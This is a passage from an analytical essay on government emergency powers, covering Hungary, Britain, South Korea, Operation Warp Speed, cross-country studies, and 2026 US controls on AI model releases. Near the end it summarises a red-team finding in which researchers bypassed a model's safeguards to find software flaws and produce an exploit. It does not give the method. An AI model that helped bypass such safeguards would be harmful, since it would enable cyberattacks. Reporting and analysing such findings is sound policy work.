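Speed may still have mattered, but these results suggest that slower democracies may have made up for it in other ways, for example by having better information. A government that can close a city overnight may lose weeks beforehand because people are afraid to report bad news. In Wuhan, police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new disease, and the authorities locked down the city only on 23 January.

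Breaking democratic rules does not seem to have saved lives either. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, tracked violations of democratic standards in 144 countries during 2020 and found no link with lower reported mortality. They counted only measures that were clearly discriminatory, abusive, disproportionate or unnecessary, such as police violence or an emergency law with no end date, so an ordinary lockdown was not a violation.

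### Hungary's rule by decree

Under Hungary's constitution, the government could declare a "state of danger" and issue decrees that overrode statutes, but the decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger on 11 March 2020. It then asked parliament to extend its COVID-19 decrees, including future ones, for as long as the emergency lasted. Opposition parties were willing to agree to a 90-day extension, but the government refused. On 30 March, its two-thirds majority passed a law extending the decrees with no end date, by 137 votes to 53.

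*Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) used Hungary's emergency law as its leading example of how the pandemic could damage democracy. Parliament could withdraw its consent at any time, but this was a weak safeguard because Orbán's party controlled parliament. The law also permanently changed the criminal code, introducing prison sentences of up to five years for spreading false or distorted claims that hampered the response to an emergency.

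The government ended the emergency on 18 June, less than twelve weeks after the law passed and sooner than the opposition's limit would have required. But parliament had just passed another law that let the government declare a medical emergency for six months at a time, on the advice of the chief medical officer, and renew it without a parliamentary vote. The government declared one immediately, and it returned to the state of danger that autumn.

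| State of danger declared | Reason | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2020 | COVID-19 | 18 June 2020 |
| 4 November 2020 | COVID-19 | 8 February 2021 |
| 8 February 2021 | COVID-19 | End of May 2022 |
| 25 May 2022 | War in Ukraine | Still in force at the end of 2025 |

Hungary's later emergencies had end dates, but parliament kept extending them. To declare the last one, the government first needed a constitutional amendment, because war in a neighbouring country had not been a ground for a state of danger. A tally of emergencies that ended would count Hungary as a success three times, although the government could rule by decree for most of the following five years.

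The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* traces Hungary's overlapping emergencies to one over migration in 2015, and notes that they often gave the government powers unrelated to the crisis. In April 2020, for example, a decree transferred the area around a Samsung factory, along with its local tax revenue, from the opposition-run town of Göd to the county, which Orbán's party controlled. Parliament later provided for such zones in an ordinary statute.

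### The Coronavirus Act

Britain's Coronavirus Act passed the House of Commons in one day, on 23 March 2020, and became law two days later. It let officials detain people who might be infectious, move court hearings to video and bring retired nurses back to work. Most of the powers were due to expire after two years. The government had offered only a debate after the first year, but when members of parliament objected, it agreed to a vote every six months. If the Commons voted against keeping the temporary powers, they would have to end within 21 days.

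The House of Commons voted to keep the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved them without a recorded vote in October 2021. Members had to accept or reject all the powers together, so opposing one meant voting against the rest. The government dropped some early, and most of the others expired on schedule in March 2022.

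Haste led to mistakes. In their first review of charges brought under the Act's rules on infectious people, in May 2020, prosecutors found that all 44 were wrong. Many of the defendants had been out during the lockdown, with nothing to suggest that they were infected.

The six-monthly votes also did not cover the most important restrictions, because ministers ordered the lockdowns under the 1984 law. That law let them put a rule into force immediately and ask parliament to approve it afterwards. The first lockdown rules for England took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. That September, facing a rebellion in his own party, the health secretary promised to hold votes on major national restrictions before they took effect, where possible. An expiry date on one emergency law is of limited use if the government can do the same things under another.

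Over 90 percent of nearly 60 democracies put expiry dates in their emergency orders, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*. The time limits ranged from seven days in New Zealand to two years in Britain. Hungary and the United States were among the countries that set no expiry date.

### South Korea's ordinary law

South Korea acted quickly without a constitutional state of emergency. After mishandling a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, it had revised its infectious disease law to give officials clearer powers to test people and trace their contacts. The revised rules also let regulators authorize unapproved tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases, officials met test manufacturers and promised quick authorization. They authorized the first commercial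 test on 4 February. South Korea never ordered a national lockdown, and it reported fewer than 1,000 deaths in 2020.

*Taking Stock After Two Years of Covid-19* (2022), a review by the pro-democracy intergovernmental organization International IDEA, treats the South Korean law as a notable success but identifies a privacy problem. Officials withheld the names of infected people but published their movements in enough detail for others to recognize some of them.

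Relying on ordinary law is not always safer than declaring an emergency. Turkey also avoided a declaration, and used a 90-year-old public health statute. According to International IDEA, many of Turkey's measures had a doubtful legal basis and escaped scrutiny by parliament and the courts. A formal declaration would at least have required the government to follow a procedure. South Korea had an advantage because its legislature had debated pandemic powers between outbreaks, when there was time.

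### How many emergency powers ended

In April 2020, Lührmann and colleagues from V-Dem, a Sweden-based project that measures democracy, judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic and another 34 at medium risk.

Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, examined what governments in 144 countries did between March 2020 and June 2021. They found that only 13 governments had committed no violations of democratic standards throughout, while 44 had committed major ones in at least one quarter. Thirty-nine had seriously limited the role of the legislature. But the number of major violators fell from 37 in the spring of 2020 to 19 a year later, while the number of countries with no violations doubled to 34. They concluded that the worst fears "have not materialized", although many emergency measures still had no time limit.

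Courts contributed to the improvement in some countries. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In El Salvador, however, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention, and in May 2021 his allies in the legislature removed the judges who had ruled against him. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that courts also sometimes forced governments to withdraw measures that were useful against the virus, including some quarantine and testing rules.

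Governments themselves ended many of the emergencies, but they often declared new ones later. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 in force in March 2020 and an average of 51 after 1 July that year. By March 2022, about a fifth of the countries that had declared an emergency were still under their first one, and another 44 percent had declared a new one after the first ended.

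All 50 American states declared emergencies, and half had ended them by 25 February 2022, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). Emergencies were still active in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governorship, but in only 8 of the 23 where Republicans did, so the virus cannot explain all the variation. Close to 35 states had ended their emergencies by the middle of the year, according to Governing. California ended its emergency in February 2023, nearly three years after declaring it.

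Some states also changed their rules on emergency powers. In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters approved constitutional amendments that end a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. A governor can still act on the first day, though critics worried that the change would slow the response to the next disaster.

With a reversal probability of 0.7 (35 out of 50), the threshold in the earlier calculation falls to about 18 (45 − 39 × 0.7), roughly half the figure for American national emergencies. The probability estimate covers formal declarations, not every rule made under them, and as Hungary shows, a declaration can end without the government losing much power. It is still the best evidence so far that democracies can give up emergency powers on a large scale.

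They probably did so because most voters had felt the restrictions themselves. David Cole objected that counter-terrorism powers mostly burdened other people. An emergency power over AI developers would directly burden only a few companies, so in this respect it would resemble sanctions more than a lockdown. Voters might hardly notice if it stayed in force.

### Operation Warp Speed

Governments could also move faster without giving anyone new power over citizens. In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of its health and defence departments to produce a COVID-19 vaccine. The programme is a clear example of technical fast-tracking, which shortens an approval process while keeping the law and its overseers in place.

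Developing a vaccine normally takes years, partly because companies do not want to pay for the next stage before they know the last one succeeded. The government took over much of that financial risk, so companies could run the stages at the same time.

| Stage | Usual order | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Finished before tests on people | Partly alongside the first tests on people |
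| Human trials | Each phase waits for the results of the one before | Phases overlapped |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After successful trials | During the trials |
| Regulator's review | After the company submits all its data | Began as data arrived |

Pfizer paid to develop its vaccine, but the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses if regulators authorized it. In its main trial, about 43,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo. Of the 170 people who then fell ill with COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. Because the two groups were about the same size, the vaccine prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162).

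The government planned to shorten vaccine development from a typical 73 months to 14. Regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Warp Speed was only partly responsible for the time saved. Scientists had already spent years on the technology and on related viruses, and the infection was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough cases.

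Warp Speed risked money by making vaccine doses before knowing whether they worked, but waited for evidence before giving them to the public, because an injection can't be undone and could harm people's health. This reduced the harm from waiting while keeping the option to reject a vaccine. Governments could treat AI in a similar way by paying for test facilities, inspectors and draft standards while the legislature is still debating the law. The EU's late start on technical standards for high-risk AI shows the problem with leaving this preparation until later.

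### Who could still refuse

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not Warp Speed's managers, had to authorize the vaccines the program had paid for. It did so under a procedure called emergency use authorization, which Congress created in 2004. Once the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies such authorizations, the FDA may authorize an unlicensed product if the evidence makes it reasonable to believe the product may be effective. The known and potential benefits must also outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

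Emergency authorization requires less evidence than a full licence, but the FDA raised the standard for COVID-19 vaccines because healthy people would receive them. It asked for a large trial showing that the vaccine prevented at least half of cases, with at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the volunteers. Independent monitoring boards could pause a trial. Outside advisers discussed the results in public and backed Pfizer's vaccine by 17 votes to 4, with one abstention. Emergency authorization saved roughly eight months, since the vaccine did not get its full licence until August 2021.

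The FDA's independence mattered in practice. Its two-month rule made it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, and the White House held the rule up. On 6 October the FDA published it anyway, in papers for its advisers, and the White House gave way. If one official had been in charge of both producing and approving vaccines, and had wanted a vaccine before the election, nobody could have insisted on the extra weeks.

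More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying in early December, and Britain's regulator authorized the same vaccine nine days before the FDA did, so critics can object that those weeks were too long. But doses were scarce at first, so an earlier decision would have protected relatively few people, and a mistake could have made many others refuse the vaccine.

### Where fast-tracking failed

The same procedure worked badly when the FDA accepted weak evidence. In March 2020 it authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients, after President Trump promoted it. Trials then found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew the authorization 79 days after granting it. The FDA still reversed its decision more readily than governments reverse most emergency laws, because it could end the measure itself as soon as the evidence changed.

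The emergency procedure delayed testing in the United States. Laboratories could normally use their own tests without the FDA's permission, but once the government declared an emergency in February 2020, officials required authorization. The government's own test was faulty, and the FDA did not relax the rule until 29 February. By then South Korea had been using commercially made tests for weeks. In March the FDA loosened the rules too much, letting companies sell antibody tests without reviewing them. Many were inaccurate, and the FDA tightened the rules in May.

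Even a good vaccine trial can miss rare harms. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700 (statisticians estimate this limit by dividing three by the number of people). The FDA authorized Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021, and it was later found to cause a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. Officials paused its use that April, after six reported cases among 6.8 million doses. After a fast approval, someone therefore needs to keep monitoring for harms and have the power to withdraw the approval.

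Speed also made spending harder to supervise. Warp Speed signed some of its contracts through a private intermediary, which kept details from the public. Zielonka (2023) writes in *The challenge of instant democracy* that when the European Parliament asked for records of the EU's vaccine negotiations, it appeared that the Commission's president had usually negotiated by WhatsApp and that the messages were customarily deleted. In May 2025 an EU court found that the Commission had given no plausible explanation for being unable to produce the president's texts with Pfizer's chief executive. Publishing the contracts and keeping the messages would not have delayed vaccination.

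The programme's own delays came in the final step, giving people the vaccine. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then, even though factories had shipped more than 12 million doses. State health departments, which had to organize the injections, had asked for at least $8 billion to prepare, but Congress did not approve the money until late December.

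## What cross-country studies find about states of emergency

The emergencies described so far come from a few countries, and many are famous because they went badly. Researchers have also compiled lists of hundreds of emergencies around the world, most of them obscure, and compared what happened in the countries that declared them. Democracies have declined more often under a state of emergency than without one, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline the emergencies caused.

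### Sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, tested whether states of emergency go together with autocratization, a measurable decline in a country's democratic institutions. They say theirs was the first statistical test of this. Using V-Dem's measure of democracy, which draws on the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, they identified 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down.

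The two researchers then matched these cases with lists of emergencies from two other sources. They adjusted for other things that can affect a democracy, including economic development and inequality, and found that democracies were 59 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one (*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

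The figure rose to 75 percent in the revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020). Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the increase presumably came from changes to the data or the statistical model rather than new cases. If such changes can move the estimate by 16 points, the exact number is not very reliable.

The absolute risk is smaller than these percentages may suggest. Fifty-four declines among 60 countries in 43 years come to about 2 percent per country per year (54 ÷ 2,580). This figure is rough because some of the countries were not democracies throughout and the average includes years under an emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year is 2 percent, a 75 percent increase raises it to 3.5 percent. Over five years, the chance of a decline goes from about 10 percent to about 16 percent. Most democracies under an emergency therefore do not decline, but six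 percentage points is a large increase when a country may lose its democracy.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that democracy collapsed in 86 percent of the cases where a serious decline coincided with an emergency. Declines without an emergency may end in collapse just as often, so this figure does not show that emergencies make collapse more likely once a decline is under way.

Governments declared a record number of emergencies in 2020, yet *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites assessments that the pandemic caused no further autocratization that year and had only a limited effect in 2021. The low yearly risk of decline helps explain how this can be consistent with Lührmann and Rooney. Even if 100 democracies had all spent the year under an emergency, an increase in that risk from 2 to 3.5 percent would have meant three or four declines instead of two, a difference too small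 to distinguish from chance.

### Scoring emergency constitutions

About 90 percent of constitutions now have emergency provisions, though they differ a good deal in what they let a government do. France adopted the first modern ones in 1795. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt found only 17 countries that had ever dropped such provisions, and all except Austria later brought them back. At least 137 countries declared a national emergency between 1985 and 2014. That count comes from an update of data first collected for *Emergency and Escape*, a study of how governments suspend their obligations under human rights treaties.

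Bjørnskov and Voigt argue that any emergency constitution has to answer six questions, at least implicitly. The figures in the table are for 2017.

| Question | How constitutions answer it |
|---|---|
| What justifies an emergency? | War in 49 percent, internal security in 39, disasters in 38, "general danger" in 26 |
| Who can declare one? | The head of state in 81 percent, up from 59 percent in 1950 |
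| Who can end it? | 36 percent set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions |
| Who checks that the government's measures are legal? | Legislatures or courts, with no data on how this has changed |
| Who uses the powers? | Normally the head of the executive, but sometimes the military, again with no data on trends |
| What extra powers do they get? | 69 percent allow the suspension of rights |

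One index for comparing countries runs from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for no effective limits, and averages six scores. Three measure how easily a government can declare a state of emergency: who can declare it, who must approve it, and how broad the permitted reasons are. The other three measure the powers the government may gain: to dissolve parliament, to suspend rights, and to censor the media or seize property.

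Each constitution's score is the average of six items, and a higher score means the government has more emergency power. Suppose a constitution lets the government declare an emergency (1) but requires the legislature's approval (0). It accepts "general danger" as a reason (1), forbids dissolving parliament (0), lets the government suspend some rights (0.67), and allows neither censorship nor seizure of property (0). It scores 0.44, but would score 0.61 if it didn't require approval. Ghana's score rose from 0.14 under its 1957 constitution to 0.51 under its 1969 constitution, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31.

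Averaging these rules is crude because one rule can defeat another. In Weimar Germany, the president could defeat the Reichstag's power to annul his decrees by dissolving it, but in the index a strict approval rule only offsets a power of dissolution. Bjørnskov and Voigt weight the six parts equally because there is no accepted theory of which matter most. They also sorted 351 constitutions into six families and placed Hungary's in the one they call "strong legislature", but the legislature was little protection when Viktor Orbán's party held two thirds of its seats.

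The index also covers only constitutions, so it leaves out statutes such as the US National Emergencies Act and the French law of 1955. It does not score who can end an emergency, although that is one of the six questions. It therefore cannot show whether an expiry date or a vote on renewal makes a government more likely to give up its emergency powers.

The index does help to predict when governments declare emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) review their earlier work in *This time is different?* and report that governments declare emergencies more often where the constitution makes it easy. But countries whose constitutions have no emergency provisions declare more emergencies than countries whose constitutions do, usually by relying on ordinary statutes.

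The review also reports two findings on whether emergency powers work. When natural disasters of the same type affected similar numbers of people, more died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. And countries that declared an emergency after a terrorist attack later suffered more attacks than those that did not. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that executives use the powers to benefit themselves rather than to save lives. They may be right, but a country that gives its executive wide powers may also have poor hospitals, and a government that expects more attacks has good reason to declare an emergency.

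### Unlawful emergencies and the second chamber

Governments do not always follow the rules that the index measures. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful because the government declared the emergency without proper authority, exceeded its powers during it, or kept it in force longer than the constitution allowed. Autocracies committed these violations more often than democracies. According to the 2021 version of the paper, violations were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

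Emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second legislative chamber had to approve them. This is the opposite of what Hamilton's argument for repeated examination implies, and it complicates the case for adding vetoes.

The definition of an unlawful emergency may explain part of this. If two presidents each declare an emergency with the consent of one chamber, but only one country's constitution also requires the consent of a senate, that country's president has acted unlawfully and the other has not, though both did the same thing. A constitution that allowed a president to do anything would produce no unlawful emergencies. The second chamber may also cause some violations, because a president who expects it to refuse has a reason not to ask for its consent. The evidence is also thin. In the 2021 version, the finding that countries with two chambers had more unlawful emergencies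 came from only 97 declarations, all made in response to domestic events.

The pandemic reversed the pattern for democracies. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. Both results could arise because stricter constitutions are easier to violate. But that wouldn't explain why more permissive emergency provisions also raised the risk, since a permissive constitution should be harder to violate. Perhaps governments with broad powers become careless about the limits that remain.

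### Which emergencies are dangerous

Natural disasters and political crises also seem to differ in their effects on democracy. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied well-established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made domestic events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court, opposition parties able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency rules. These safeguards therefore seem to matter even in established democracies.

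*Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, an article from IGCC, a University of California research institute, reports a less reassuring finding from a study of nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021. Repeated natural disasters can cause democratic decline, mainly through emergency measures that are difficult to reverse. The effect was clearest in states less able to respond to public grievances. Both findings may be right, because one flood in a rich, stable democracy can affect it differently from a series of floods in a country whose government cannot rebuild the houses.

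*Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?* examined human rights between 1981 and 2008 during emergencies that governments had officially reported under an international treaty. Autocracies committed more violations during these emergencies, while democracies showed no statistically significant increase. However, governments that report their emergencies may be more careful than most.

The political scientist Bryan Rooney has compiled a longer record of emergency rules. For his dissertation, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* (2017), he read 147 constitutions, more than 500 amendments and many statutes, so his work covers some of the law that Bjørnskov and Voigt's index leaves out. He then published the Democratic Emergency Powers dataset, described in *Emergency powers in democratic states* (2019), which records how the formal rules of government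 change during an emergency in every democracy from 1800 to 2012.

In *Emergency Powers in Democracies and International Conflict*, Rooney found that democracies with stronger emergency powers were more likely to enter international conflicts. He argues that strong emergency powers give leaders a reason to invite crises that would let them use those powers. If he is right, emergency laws affect how often emergencies occur, as well as how governments respond to them.

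### Whether emergencies cause the decline

Lührmann and Rooney called emergencies "a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy" in 2019, and added that they might also make the illness worse. Telling a symptom from a cause is the main difficulty in all this research, because a coup attempt or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and can also damage democracy directly.

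An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose democracy declines in 4 percent of crisis years and 1.5 percent of calm years, and a state of emergency has no effect on either rate. Governments declare emergencies mostly during crises.

| Type of year | Number of years | Declines | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis, with an emergency | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |
| Crisis, without one | 800 | 32 | 4% |
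| Calm, with an emergency | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Calm, without one | 7,200 | 108 | 1.5% |
| All years with an emergency | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |
| All years without one | 8,000 | 140 | 1.75% |

In the example, democratic decline looks 71 percent more likely under an emergency, close to Lührmann and Rooney's result, even though the emergencies do not cause it. Adjusting for economic development and inequality would not remove this false association, because both change slowly and crises come suddenly. Comparing crisis years only with other crisis years would remove it in the example, but real crises vary in severity, and the worst ones are the most likely to bring both an emergency and a decline.

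Leaders who already mean to weaken democracy may also declare emergencies for that purpose. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared one after the failed coup of 2016. According to Good Authority, his government then jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Turkish democracy had already been declining for years, but the emergency gave Erdoğan the power to issue decrees with the force of law. Even when a leader already has bad intentions, an emergency matters if it lets him achieve more than he otherwise could, as Article 48 did for Hitler.

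Researchers have tried to get around the problem in two ways. Some study natural disasters, which politicians don't cause, but a hurricane can weaken a democracy by impoverishing people and setting off protests, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Rooney used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. He chose how specific a country's constitution is, assuming that this affects the strength of its emergency powers but has no separate effect on war. That assumption is open to doubt, since detailed constitutions may be newer or may come from countries with a violent past. Because Rooney studied international conflict, even a perfect test would not show that emergencies erode democracy.

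Researchers' lists of emergencies may leave out harmless ones. For the pandemic, Bjørnskov and Voigt identified declarations from international news reports and required two independent sources for each. International news may never cover an emergency that a government declares after a local flood and ends two weeks later. If researchers miss many harmless emergencies, they will overestimate the danger of the average one. Case studies are even more selective. The Israel Democracy Institute chose countries such as Hungary and India because their democracies had declined, so its comparison can show how leaders misuse emergency powers but not how often.

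Governments that act without a declaration cause the opposite error. During the pandemic, Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government imposed a national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. A study of formal declarations would count both countries as having no emergency. If rule by undeclared decree also harms democracy, the comparison group looks worse than it should, and the study underestimates the danger.

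### What the studies imply about reversal

None of these findings gives a figure for the reversal probability. Lührmann and Rooney measure whether a democracy declines, but a country can remain democratic while keeping a useless emergency power for decades, as the United States has. The count of 115 unlawful emergencies does not help much either, because it includes emergencies that overran their legal limit but not those that a government lawfully renewed year after year.

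The closest evidence is *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), which looks at how quickly institutions and civil liberties recovered after 850 emergencies. Recovery is a better test than the date an emergency formally ended, since Hungary's government could end one and keep much of its power. A "fair share" of countries recovered very rapidly. In others, recovery took a long time or may never have happened. It was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power in an emergency.

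That last finding affects the option-value threshold of 45 − 39r. The earlier examples treated r, the probability of reversal, as independent of the size of the power. If larger powers are harder to take back, r should be lower for them. Suppose a government returns a narrow power eight times in ten and a sweeping one four times in ten. The thresholds are then about 14 and 29, so the sweeping power needs a much more urgent reason, even without counting the greater damage it could do. These two probabilities are invented, and only the direction of the difference comes from the research.

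Better estimates would require records of when each emergency power ended and whether the danger had passed by then. The newest dataset, from *EmPower Data* (Stewart 2024), lists declarations of emergency and martial law from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places they applied to. That should help researchers separate local emergencies from national ones, but they would still have to judge when each danger was over.

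None of these studies examines emergencies over a technology. President Biden declared one in August 2023, over American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, but that was too late to be included in any of the datasets. A government facing an AI emergency might have to call it a "general danger", a ground that about a quarter of constitutions accept. The emergency would be man-made, so it would be more like the emergencies that Peltz links to democratic decline than like a flood. But the comparison is inexact, because most past man-made crises did not involve a technology that could make the government more powerful.

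## The US government's control of AI model releases in 2026

In June 2026, without declaring an emergency, the Trump administration began deciding who could use the most capable American AI models. It used an export-control law, an unpublished voluntary framework, and requests that companies found hard to refuse. No law requires a licence to release a model, but developers came to need the government's approval in practice, which critics call de facto licensing.

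| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and both models go offline |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for some American organizations; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
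| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, a day after Commerce lifts the controls |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | Officials reportedly finish the voluntary framework but do not publish it |
| 29 September | The White House unveils a second order and an accord with six companies |

### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden had already regulated AI developers without a new law. His executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, their protections against theft of the model, and the results of their safety tests.

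Critics objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure military supplies, and that a president who wanted to supervise AI should ask Congress for the power. The order's defenders could reply that it only required companies to share information and gave nobody the power to block a model. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could end the reporting requirement without Congress because an executive order had created it.

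### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April changed the new administration's attitude. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company gave it only to a group of partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, for defensive use.

The White House first considered stricter oversight than it adopted. In May the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A draft order asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to the San Mateo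 Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. On 2 June he signed, without a ceremony, a version with a 30-day limit.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and cites no particular statute as authority for the framework.

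The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order sets no date for public release and does not define a trusted partner or give criteria for choosing one. The legal scholar Heath, in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, notes that the government and a developer could restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

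### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The ban would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

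Americans lost access too, because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. As the R Street Institute points out, opening an account requires an email address but no proof of nationality. Users can also disguise their location with cheap software. Anthropic said it disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality immediately (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

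The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a rule could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

The letter was probably intended to cause the shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. That concern would apply to American hackers as well as foreign ones.

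### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a draft rule or public comment. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the method was not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

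Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that replaced decades of emergency export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both. The regulation concerns a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Danes and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The Act lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology, but that does not make a conversation with a model an export, because the user gets an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

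The government could answer that foreigners can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the possibility of copying has not been enough to block access before. Export rules let companies share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

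Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority at least plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help somebody build cyberattack tools. However, he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Its members evidently doubted that existing law covered it.

### The Amazon report

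The letter included no evidence. Anthropic later identified the trigger as a report by researchers at Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, a supplier and a competitor. The researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary.

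David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown a way around the safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

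Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a model's dangerous abilities in general. It expects people to find such techniques eventually, for Fable and for every other company's models.

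Much of this disagreement is about whether other public models could do as well as Fable on the same prompts, which an outsider could have tested quickly. If they could, withdrawing Fable alone protected hardly anyone. Anthropic ran that test itself after the shutdown, and it had an obvious interest in the result. An official could also reasonably worry that a method that had found minor flaws would find serious ones when other people used it. Nobody independent of both sides examined these claims before the models went offline.

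Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. For an ordinary licence application, the State, Defense and Energy departments would have taken part in the decision.

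### What Anthropic could do about it

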